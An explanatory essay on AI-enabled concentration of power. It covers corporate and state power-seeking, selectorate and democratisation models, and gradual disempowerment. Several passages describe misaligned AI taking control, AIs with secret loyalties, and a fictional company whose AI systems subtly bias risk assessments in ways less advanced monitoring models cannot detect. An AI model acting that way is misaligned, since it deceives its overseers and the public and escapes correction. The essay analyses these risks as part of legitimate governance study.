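# Power-seeking institutions, power-seeking AI, and the problem of controlling both

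## The argument in outline

Artificial intelligence could let a small number of people, companies or governments gain control over everybody else, a prospect known as AI-enabled concentration of power. Institutions such as corporations and governments have always had to act through people, and those people can resist. Employees can quit, soldiers can refuse orders, and officials can delay. Researchers in AI governance worry that AI systems could take over this work, leaving institutions with far fewer people they need to listen to. Anything strong enough to restrain such an institution, or an AI that seeks power of its own, could also become the same kind of danger.

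None of this requires the AI to malfunction, as a small example from German petrol stations shows. Software that sets pump prices automatically became widely available to them in 2017, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on competition. They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden breaks in each station's pricing and found most of them around the time the software spread. Because stations that choose to adopt may differ from the rest in ways that also affect profits, the researchers relied on adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters instead of each station's own choice. An earlier working-paper version reported that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had local competition. In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the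 software, but rose by 28% when both did.

The software did what a station owner would want, at drivers' expense. These figures could have arisen without the owners agreeing on prices.

A dispute over rents in the United States was similar. Federal prosecutors alleged that RealPage, a Texas software company, used confidential data shared by competing landlords to set rents, and that some features of its product limited price cuts. Under a settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current nonpublic data and accept a court-appointed monitor. It would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported. If the allegations were right, the tenants needed somebody with power over the company, because better engineering would not have helped them.

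### Power

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". They adapt this from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". The word "including" makes their definition broader than Weber's, because it also covers an actor that gets what it wants when nobody objects.

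The wider definition includes both "power to" and "power over". "Power to" is the ability to do something, such as build a bridge. "Power over" is the ability to make other people do things they would rather not do, such as forcing a town to accept the bridge by threatening to close its only factory. A firm can gain "power to" without anyone else losing any, but "power over" is closer to zero-sum, especially in war and politics, where one side's gain is usually another's loss. AI most obviously increases "power to", since a small team with good AI systems can get more done, and the worry is about how that turns into "power over".

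The sociologist Michael Mann divides power into four kinds by its source. Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and wealth, military power from organised force, and political power from running a state. Holders of one kind can often trade it for another, as when a rich donor finances a candidate, but the exchange is imperfect. A senior civil servant, for example, may have great influence over policy but neither money nor a following. Stead and Hobbs describe ways AI could disempower people in all four areas. Whoever controls the AI systems that people get their information from can influence what those people believe. An owner of indispensable computing infrastructure can dictate terms to the businesses and governments that rely on it. Automated surveillance and enforcement make coercion easier. An official with privileged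 access to a government's administrative AI could use it to overwhelm the institutions meant to limit that official.

### Whose goals the AI serves

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people want it to. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) observed that many definitions of alignment do not specify which people, and they distinguished two kinds. An AI has direct alignment, or operator alignment, if it reliably does what its operator wants, where the operator is the person or institution whose instructions it follows. It has social alignment if its actions also respect the interests of everyone they affect.

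Korinek and Balwit give the example of a developer named Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but it also increases political polarisation. If Mark finds this out and carries on, they call it a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal he gave it but harmed the rest of society. If he is dismayed by the polarisation, they call it a failure of direct alignment, because he gave the system a narrower goal than the one he really had. The software and the damage can be identical in both cases, with only Mark's wishes differing, so we can't tell from an AI's alignment with its operator whether the operator wants anything good.

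Courts have begun to hear real cases similar to this example, though over a different harm. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in how they designed or operated their platforms. The case was brought by a 20-year-old woman who said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $6 million, which Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) described as minuscule for companies worth trillions.

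Economists call such a harm an externality, meaning an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor are compensated for it. Social alignment permits some externalities. Korinek and Balwit accept that a system that creates a lot of value and displaces some jobs may be worth having, if society would choose that balance. People often disagree about such balances, and no voting rule reliably turns everybody's preferences into one consistent ranking. So Korinek and Balwit settle for a weaker standard, under which an AI is socially aligned as long as it does not contradict choices that people generally agree on.

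A misaligned AI, by contrast, pursues goals that neither its operator nor society intended.

### The six premises

1. Corporations and governments seek power, and their goals diverge from public welfare. Seeking power means acting to gain or keep it, either for its own sake or because it helps with whatever else the actor wants. A company that wants profit has a use for market share and friendly laws, and a party that wants to build hospitals must first win office. Philosophers dispute whether an organisation can literally have goals (the problem of group agency), but Korinek and Balwit simply call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. The premise allows for a good deal of overlap between an institution's goals and the public's. What matters is that they sometimes come apart, and that the gap is sometimes large.

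2. What holds these institutions in check is largely their dependence on people. Stead and Hobbs describe this dependence at two levels. A head of state relies on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might back a rival, and the head of a company relies on a board and senior executives. Below them are the people who work, buy things, serve in the army and cooperate with the authorities, and who can bargain with all of that. The premise says "largely" because elections, courts and foreign rivals also limit what institutions do. How far those limits would hold without the cooperation of many people is a separate question.

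3. AI can remove that dependence. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a nonprofit that gives career advice. A project of that size run by AI systems would need far fewer people, and its leaders would have far fewer people to persuade. How close AI is to this depends partly on how much work it can finish unaided. One measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, that a model would be expected to complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5, which it added to its results in August 2025, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning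 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are weaker where the work calls for judgment, Newsroom America also reported: METR had them design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

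4. Power may then concentrate and stay concentrated. The extreme case has a name, extreme power concentration, and Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for it. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the new order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grows enormously rich through AI meets the first condition and perhaps neither of the others. A brutal regime that falls after ten years fails the last one.

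5. Preventing this, or restraining an AI that seeks power itself, takes a strong controller. An AI might seek power without anybody having asked it to, because of what researchers call instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, and power is one of them. A controller is whoever or whatever has the job of restraining dangerous AI or dangerous institutions. It could be a national regulator, an international body, a leading AI company or another AI. It has to be strong because the actors it restrains will resist, and prevailing over resistance is what Weber meant by power.

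6. A strong controller can become a power-seeker too. 80,000 Hours gives a simple case: more government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for government officials to do so. Good intentions don't settle the matter. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfect altruist who operates an AI on society's behalf, and point out that this altruist becomes a dictator as soon as society's real preferences differ from the altruist's idea of them.

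Together, the premises imply that if the unaided checks on powerful institutions weaken, somebody has to supply new ones, and whoever does so then needs checking as well. The argument is worded cautiously ("can", "may"), so its conclusion is that there is a serious risk, the size of which depends on how likely each step is. A reader could accept some steps and reject others. One reader could agree that AI will free governments from their need for soldiers and clerks, but deny that a strong controller is the only remedy, perhaps because many weaker checks could do the same job. Another could think human institutions will stay accountable and worry only about the AI.

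### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Rule by a few through AI is the outcome in which a president, a chief executive or a small circle commands AI systems that obey. The arrangement works for the people at the top because operator alignment holds. It might begin with a power grab, meaning an illegitimate seizure of control over a government or another major institution. It might also begin with one company or country becoming rich enough to ignore everybody else.

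Rule by AI means that misaligned systems take control in pursuit of their own goals, and the people who built and operated them lose power along with the rest of humanity. Some of the remedies conflict. Making AI more obedient to its operator lowers this risk, but it also gives a would-be dictator a more dependable tool. 80,000 Hours also notes that people who fear an AI might turn on them have a reason not to attempt a power grab with it.

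The remaining possibility is a slow, unplanned loss of human influence, which researchers call gradual disempowerment. Firms replace workers because machines cost less. Governments come to rely more on taxes from AI companies and less on taxes on wages. At present, as 80,000 Hours points out, a government has a selfish reason to look after its citizens, since healthy and contented people work more productively, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. Automation could remove that reason even while elections continued on schedule. There would be no usurper to overthrow, and the process could end with a few people in charge, with AI systems in charge, or with nobody really in control.

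Real cases might not be so easy to classify. An AI could have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one actor while appearing to serve others. It would look misaligned to the army that deployed it, even though a human was benefiting. 80,000 Hours tells a fictional story with a similar ambiguity. A company called Apex AI supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers for a government council that oversees all AI development in the United States, and it holds three of the council's nine seats. Over several years, its systems tilt one risk assessment after another in the company's favour, too subtly for less advanced models to detect. Citizens would see only a gradual drift, but a handful of executives benefit from it. By 2035 these executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to.

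## Are corporations and governments power-seeking agents?

Newspapers describe Microsoft as wanting higher profits, or a government as fearing its neighbour. This may be shorthand for what managers, shareholders and ministers want or fear. If so, the premise that corporations and governments seek power is about ambitious individuals, and better individuals would solve the problem. But if organisations pursue goals of their own, replacing their leaders may change very little.

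### When a group counts as an agent

*Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has states that represent how things are, which work as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which work as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. A supermarket chain arguably meets all three conditions if it holds data on where customers live, has a growth target and opens shops near those customers to reach it.

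None of these conditions explicitly requires a brain or consciousness. List argues that firms and states count as agents because social scientists can't explain their behaviour otherwise. Economists model a firm as a single profit-maximiser, and scholars of international relations often modelled the Cold War as a game between two players. If our best explanations have to treat something as an agent, List argues, we have provisional reason to believe it is one. Pedestrians on a street fail this test as a group. So do striking workers, in List's view, because the individual strikers remain the agents even though they act together.

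A sceptic could reply that calling a group an agent is only shorthand, even if it is useful. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) gives a stronger argument for group agency, based on cases where a group's own reasoning leads it to a decision that all its members reject. In one example, the three employees who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

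| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Make the sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

They unanimously reject the sacrifice if they vote on it directly, but approve it if a chairperson takes a vote on each condition and infers the decision from the results. A group that follows the majority on every question therefore risks contradicting itself. Pettit argues that many groups avoid this by reasoning from their earlier decisions, even when most members dislike the conclusion, and that such groups have minds of their own.

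The argument depends on people voting honestly. Employee A, who opposes the sacrifice, could foresee the result and vote dishonestly that the danger was not serious. That one vote would reverse the majority on danger and defeat the proposal, and we would have to look at A's motives to understand why. Court precedent also provides some evidence against Pettit. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test that compared how much force different parts of a court's reasoning have as precedent. If the court had a mind of its own, premises that only a minority of its judges supported should bind as strongly as rationales that a majority supported. The test revealed no gap between the attitudes of the group and those of its members.

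A bench of independent judges is an unusual organisation, so this doesn't settle the matter for a car maker with 100,000 staff. But the premise requires only that an organisation's behaviour stays predictable from its goals as the people inside it come and go, which is much easier to believe than that organisations have group minds.

### Artificial agents we already live with

Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that corporations already meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A company takes in information and acts by signing contracts, suing people and selling things. Some of its knowledge is in databases and memos, but most is in the minds and skills of its staff. Kuipers puts governments, unions and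 churches in the same category.

His best example is Apple's removal of its co-founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers reasons that Apple could not have fired Jobs if the two had been the same agent. He grants that this was also a political fight among managers, but he sees no contradiction, because companies make decisions through such fights, much as competing signals between neurons determine what a brain does. The person at the top sometimes wins, as Sam Altman did when he returned to OpenAI within days of its board dismissing him in 2023.

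For states, the idea is much older. *The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) begins with the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 described the state as an "Artificiall Man", a machine like a watch but with people as its moving parts. Hobbes thought groups tended to be stupider than their members, and he wanted a state that would keep working even with an idiot on the throne. In Runciman's reading, the state's advantage is that it can act on a larger scale than any individual.

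Runciman calls the change that modern states and companies brought about "the First Singularity", after the futurists' term for a point at which machines transform human life. Economic growth took off after millennia of near-stagnation, and life expectancy more than doubled. Modern states and companies also brought global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage. These institutions spread because people could copy their design from one place to another. Runciman points out that Denmark and South Korea share this design and are both prosperous, though they have little else in common.

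Two science-fiction writers made the comparison with AI more bluntly in December 2017. One of them, Charles Stross, told a hackers' congress in Germany that corporations are "very old, very slow" AIs. In the talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, he likened them to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into them. A company has an overt goal, such as making batteries, and an implicit one, revenue, which it needs to survive. Usually it earns revenue by pursuing the overt goal. Sometimes it changes its surroundings to secure revenue, as when car makers lobby for laws that favour cars over buses and trams.

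Ted Chiang gave his version in a BuzzFeed essay, which *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) quotes at length. Elon Musk had warned of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology companies already behave like this. He thought they lack insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether a course of action is a good idea. Their leaders presumably have this ability, he argued, but capitalism does not reward them for using it. Chiang wanted companies to recover it. In a closing passage that *Corporations are robots, my friend* reproduces, he asked them to rethink how they practise capitalism but did not ask them to give it up.

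### Why such an agent seeks power

Suppose a practice earns a firm $10 million and costs the public $30 million, perhaps by polluting a river. The fine is $50 million, but the regulator has only a 10% chance of detecting the practice, so the expected fine is $5 million and the firm's expected profit is $5 million. Suppose also that $1 million of lobbying would halve the chance of detection, say by persuading legislators to cut the regulator's budget. The expected fine would fall to $2.5 million, so influence over the regulator would raise the firm's expected profit to $6.5 million, even after the cost of lobbying.

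The obvious answer is better enforcement. Without lobbying, a detection rate above 20% would make the practice unprofitable. With lobbying, the rate has to exceed 36%:

| Chance of detection before lobbying | Expected profit without lobbying | Expected profit with lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5m | $6.5m |
| 20% | $0 | $4m |
| 30% | –$5m | $1.5m |
| 40% | –$10m | –$1m |

Lobbying is also worth more against a stronger regulator. At a 10% detection rate it saves the firm $2.5 million in expected fines, and at 30% it saves $7.5 million. So the firm has the most reason to gain power over the officials who could stop it. This calculation leaves out damage to the firm's reputation and the risk of prison for its managers, either of which could reverse the result.

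Real companies seem to behave roughly like this. Yu and Yu studied corporate lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2004, together with large frauds that came to light in those years. Regulators were 38% less likely to detect fraud at firms that lobbied, and these firms evaded detection for 117 days longer on average. If lobbying caused all of that 38% difference, it would cut the expected fine in the example from $5 million to $3.1 million, a saving that still exceeds the cost of lobbying. However, the sample can't include undiscovered frauds, and firms that lobby probably differ from others in many ways.

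In *Lobbying Against Enforcement*, Steel found that politically active firms raised their lobbying spending by about 32% when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, investigated them. This is good evidence that companies try to buy protection, though it doesn't show that they get it. *Former Members of the US Congress and Fraud Enforcement* comes closer to showing that they do. It found that when companies with former members of Congress on their boards committed fraud, they went undetected for longer and paid lower penalties when caught. Some lobbying may be more innocent, such as when a bank truthfully convinces its regulator that it manages its risks well.

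Governments face a similar calculation. Suppose a government is a year from an election and needs votes in a few close districts. It has the state bank make cheap loans there, although the loans will cost the country more than the districts gain. Voters elsewhere would punish the government if the national auditor exposed the scheme before the election, but the auditor is overworked and probably won't. Replacing the auditor with a loyal colleague would bring a few days of bad headlines, but it would make exposure even less likely, both for this scheme and for later ones, so the government has a reason to do that too. A loyal auditor is as useful to ministers who want to end child poverty as to ministers who want to enrich their friends.

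A firm or government can seek power even if nobody in it loves power or calculates that power would be useful. Kuipers thinks companies go through something like natural selection. Those that fail to protect their wealth go out of business or get taken over, so the remaining companies behave as if they had a drive to survive. Similarly, political parties that neglect winning don't end up in government. Companies can't vote, but they can spend money to influence people who do, and AI companies and their investors have begun to do so. Kuipers also points out that companies have no fixed lifespan, so their wealth can compound for generations, though few manage this. Stross put the typical life of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, at 60 years in the 1950s and under 20 by 2017.

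### The East India Company and the cigarette makers

The East India Company began as a business and ended up ruling much of India. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade in Asia, and it later hired soldiers to protect its trading posts. In 1757 Robert Clive, one of its officers, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey after plotting with one of the ruler's commanders. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's revenues. It used this money, instead of silver shipped from Britain, to buy the Indian goods it exported. The Company kept collecting the land tax during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed perhaps millions of people in Bengal. By the early nineteenth century its army had around 200,000 men.

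It is hard to say who was seeking power here. The directors in London wanted dividends and often opposed conquest because it was expensive. Their letters could take half a year to reach India, and Clive and other officers made private fortunes in wars that the directors had not ordered. Ambitious men pursuing their own gain supplied much of the initiative, but it took an organisation to make their gains last. The Company held on to the territory, taxed it and hired more soldiers to defend it for decades after Clive's death, under a long succession of directors and governors.

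Parliament did bring the Company under control, though it took 85 years. In 1773 it lent the Company £1.4 million and imposed new rules on it. In 1784 it put a government board above the directors, and in 1813 and 1833 it ended the trade monopolies. After the rebellion of 1857, which began among the Company's Indian soldiers, Parliament handed the Company's territories to the Crown, still without giving Indians a say in who ruled them.

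The tobacco industry is a simpler case of corporate goals diverging from public welfare, and it mostly harmed its own customers, the people a market is supposed to serve best. By the end of 1953, scientists had linked smoking to lung cancer. The heads of the leading American tobacco companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm, and in January 1954 they published a newspaper statement promising to put people's health above every other consideration in their business. The companies then spent decades disputing the evidence. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had deceived the public about disease and addiction.

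Governments have mixed motives about tobacco as well. The Chinese state owns the world's largest cigarette maker, and the agency that regulates the industry also runs the company.

*The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, an earlier essay comparing companies with AI, suggests that pursuing profit may for a long time have been close to, but not the same as, improving people's lives. On this view, a company with little power has to make things people want, while one powerful enough to reshape its surroundings can also make money by doing that.

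### What holds institutions back

A serious objection is that institutions are made of people, and people can refuse, as the Company's soldiers did in 1857. The larger argument about AI depends on this objection being at least partly right. But refusing isn't always easy. An organisation can usually replace a single objector, and its culture teaches everybody else how to behave. There may also be no single order to refuse. In 1987 the passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. List recounts that an inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the ferry company, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. He and Pettit take this as a reason to hold companies themselves responsible, as well as the people in them.

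The ferry company showed little cunning, and large organisations often coordinate badly. Departments fight over budgets, and ministers leak against each other. List replies that quarrels among the members don't count against a group's agency as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its overall behaviour. That may save the definition, but incompetence still affects how dangerous a group is. A divided government is worse at grabbing power than a united one, so its citizens are often safer.

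Law has had successes too. Stross, though pessimistic, credits government regulation with making cars much safer. In the United States, smoking fell from about 42% of adults in 1965 to under 12% in recent years, with help from health warnings, taxes, advertising restrictions and lawsuits. The decline took decades partly because the industry fought back. The law also doesn't force companies to be ruthless. Kuipers reviewed American court decisions and concluded that directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests.

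Competition is less reliable. It should keep firms from overcharging, but it seems not to have done so with the German petrol stations that adopted pricing software. It can also put cautious firms at a disadvantage. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Boeing, which pressured inspectors and made unsafe design choices on its 737 MAX to keep up with competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

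Many institutions also do great good that they could not do without power. Governments working together eradicated smallpox, and a health ministry that demands more authority in an epidemic may be right to. So we can't judge whether an institution should have power just from the fact that it seeks it. This doesn't contradict the premise, which is only that the goals of institutions and the public sometimes diverge. But it does mean that getting rid of these institutions would be a terrible remedy, and none of the writers here proposes that.

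### How far the likeness to AI holds

Chiang also concluded from his comparison that fear of superintelligent AI came from technologists imagining a machine with their own attitudes, and need not reflect a real threat. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*.

Alexander accepts much of the likeness between companies and future AIs. He writes that both are non-human optimisers, and that either could know what people value without having any reason to act on it. Facebook's staff know that people enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He does not think, however, that the likeness shows the worry about AI is mistaken. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. He also disputes that the worry began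 in Silicon Valley, since it came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky before Silicon Valley took it up.

Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang's real subject was capitalism. One added that the companies most likely to build a dangerous AI are those that put money first, which makes worries about capitalism and AI hard to separate. That seems right, and the comparison can support both worries. If companies do harm by chasing a narrow goal, we have some reason to expect the same of an AI that chases one. Chiang's reassurance also looks weaker now. One reason he gave in his BuzzFeed essay was that the techniques behind AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, were no use for physical tasks such as cooking eggs. Today's models complete many hours' worth of skilled software work unaided, and an AI could do a lot of harm through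 software alone.

The likeness may be useful to lawyers. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes giving AI agents their own corporate form so that the resources they acquire can be monitored under the law. Courts could then confiscate the assets of an AI that turned out to be misaligned.

An AI could work much faster than a company, which limits the comparison between them. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that no number of employees could write an operating system in one minute. It adds that companies are also limited in the quality of their thinking, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. Regulators struggle to keep up even with companies. Stross observes that Uber had been spreading around the world for eight years before the European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that it was a taxi service. Courts would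 fall further behind an AI that worked much faster.

AI models are also easier to copy than institutions. Runciman is right that states and companies spread by reproducing a design, but a firm that opens a branch abroad must still hire and train people, who bring their own habits. An AI model is a set of files, so once a developer has trained it, anyone with the files and suitable computers can run another copy immediately.

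Companies and AIs may also differ in their unity of purpose. Stross concedes that real companies are not pure paperclip maximisers, since they at once pursue their product, their profits, new markets and the wishes of whoever is in charge. Their staff also have families, careers and consciences to think about. A thousand copies of one AI model would start out with the same dispositions, and a flaw or a secret loyalty in one would probably be in all of them. Different instructions might still set the copies against each other, and nobody yet knows how united a large AI workforce would be.

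List identifies a more basic difference. A group can't act unless some of its members act, whereas an AI system may need little or no human participation once it is running. Kuipers believes a company has no conscience of its own but hopes it could learn to draw on its employees' moral sense. In the same essay, he imagines a financial company with no human workers or shareholders, which would have no one's moral sense to draw on.

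## Why institutions need people, and what happens if AI replaces them

People's leverage over the institution they work for depends on how much it would lose if they stopped working and how cheaply it could replace them. A city's train drivers have a lot of leverage if they all strike together, while a single striking cleaner has very little. The drivers could lose that leverage if trains could drive themselves.

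Political scientists and economists modeled this leverage long before most people worried about AI. They wanted to explain why some rulers provide schools and hospitals while others only enrich their friends, and why elites that held all the power gave some of it away. We can use the same models to work out what would change if rulers needed fewer people.

### Whom a ruler has to please

Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office, since they can achieve little else in politics if they lose it. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as the voters in a democracy or the members of a ruling party. The winning coalition is the smallest part of the selectorate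 whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. It is about half the voters in a country that directly elects its president, and may be a few dozen officers in a military junta.

Leaders keep their coalition loyal with a mix of public goods, which benefit everyone, and private goods such as bribes and monopolies, which they can reserve for supporters. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which would pay for a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If the leader needs only 10 supporters, they can have $100 each, which they will prefer to the public good. If the leader needs more than 50, each supporter's share of the cash falls below $20, so they prefer the public good, and everybody else gets it too.

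The size of the selectorate matters because it affects how risky it is for a ruler's supporters to change sides. Someone who helps a challenger into office can't be sure of a place in the coalition the challenger eventually forms. In the model, the chance of a place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 10 supporters and can pick them from 1,000 party members, a defector's chance is 1%, so the ruler's supporters will put up with a great deal before they defect. In the presidential democracy the chance is 50%, so leaders have to work harder to keep their supporters.

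AI could shrink the coalition an autocrat needs. Autocrats reward military officers and senior officials largely for suppressing opposition. Writing during the Arab uprisings, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2011) called this a messy task that loyalists carry out only for good pay. If machines did this work, an autocrat who now needs 100 such people might need 10. In the example, that would make private payments a better policy than the public good. In a democracy, the size of the winning coalition depends on electoral rules, and automating the civil service doesn't change how many votes it takes to win. The theory therefore gives less cause for worry about democracies, as long as they keep holding real elections.

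Some evidence for the theory comes from within a single country, which removes many of the differences that make countries hard to compare. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared districts of Tanzania by the size of the coalition the president needed in each. Districts with small coalitions got more of what they class as private goods, such as maize vouchers and road construction, while those with large coalitions got better health care and more household electricity.

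Arena and Nicoletti built simple models on the theory's core assumptions and found that leaders of inclusive regimes would not necessarily rely on public goods. Such leaders might instead favour club goods, which benefit one group and exclude the rest, as a subsidy for one region's farmers does. Arena and Nicoletti still think the size of the coalition matters. But if they are right, a large coalition mainly protects its members, and anyone whose support a ruler no longer needs could do badly even where many others do well.

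### Why elites shared the vote

Britain gave the vote to more men in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, and much of the new spending helped the poor. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich elite agreed to this because it feared a revolution and could not stop one with promises that nobody had reason to believe.

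In a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, the elite can give the poor at most 10 a year. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth and leave the poor only 6 a year better off. The poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, perhaps when they are well organised or the army is weak. The elite pays them in those years and has no reason to pay in the others.

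If a threat arises in only one year out of ten, a payment of 10 from the elite in that year averages about 1 a year over the long run, so the poor would do better to revolt while they can. The elite can prevent this by giving them the vote, which lets them tax the rich every year and collect the full 10 each time. The elite would rather lose that money than lose everything in a revolution.

If the poor can threaten a revolution in eight years out of ten, the elite's payments average about 8 a year. That is more than the poor would gain from a revolution, so the elite can keep its monopoly on power. Oddly, then, a constant threat makes an extension of the vote less likely than a rare threat does. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

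AI might remove the threat of revolt. If automated police could stop every revolt before it spread, the elite in this model would neither pay the poor nor share power with them. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away once it is granted. Acemoglu and Robinson know that coups happen, but they think it is hard to exclude people from politics once they have the vote and have formed parties. Much of that difficulty presumably comes from people's ability to resist, which AI could reduce.

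The same difficulty with promises, known as a commitment problem, may also explain why inefficient institutions last. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, gave this explanation.

The history supports the theory only in part. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all made democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. But in *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) found conflict over the distribution of wealth in just over half of the transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2000. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept that other causes contributed in the nineteenth century, including changes in the elite's values and competition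 between its factions. That is mildly encouraging, because these causes could still operate after an elite had stopped needing workers or fearing a revolt.

### How the economy, culture and the state could drift

These models are about rulers who know what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on anyone planning anything. It claims that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. The importance of this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

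In the economy, people have influence both as workers and as customers. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn a living, and can afford it because they do useful work too. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If a firm replaces its staff with AI systems that work all night, don't need years of training and aren't subject to payroll taxes or a minimum wage, its competitors have to do the same or lose business. Young people see this coming and stop training for the work, which gives firms even more reason to use AI.

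As less income goes to wages, workers have less to spend unless the government redistributes money to them. Firms then increasingly produce what other buyers want. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder result relative disempowerment, in which people might be richer than today but still lose their say in what the economy does. In the more severe result, absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even basic needs because AI systems had outcompeted them for land, energy and raw materials.

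Culture, in the paper's broad sense, includes beliefs, customs and values as well as art. It has always needed people to pass it on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This safeguard was never strong, since many cruel ideas have lasted for centuries. It would be weaker still if AI systems produced and spread most ideas, because an idea could then succeed even if its followers did badly.

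Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on in early 2023. Users shared the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out something like Sydney in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it entertaining, so it is only weak evidence of what a culture without people would be like.

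Governments depend on people to pay taxes, provide security and apply the law. A government can't mistreat its soldiers' families too badly, because soldiers can overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Judges and officials can soften a harsh rule by using their discretion when they apply it. AI could take over much of this work, and governments would have good reasons to let it. Rival countries would be doing the same, machines might be cheaper than officials, and an AI that its operators controlled would not take bribes or build its own following.

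Citizens might like many of the results. Kulveit and colleagues expect that crime and petty corruption could fall and public services could improve. But ministers might rely on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Protests would also matter less to a government that no longer needed the protesters.

These systems can correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that they can corrupt one another just as easily. Their example is the tobacco companies, which used their profits to influence both politicians and the public. Fixing a problem in one system can also cause trouble in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, the payments would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer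 depend on them for its taxes.

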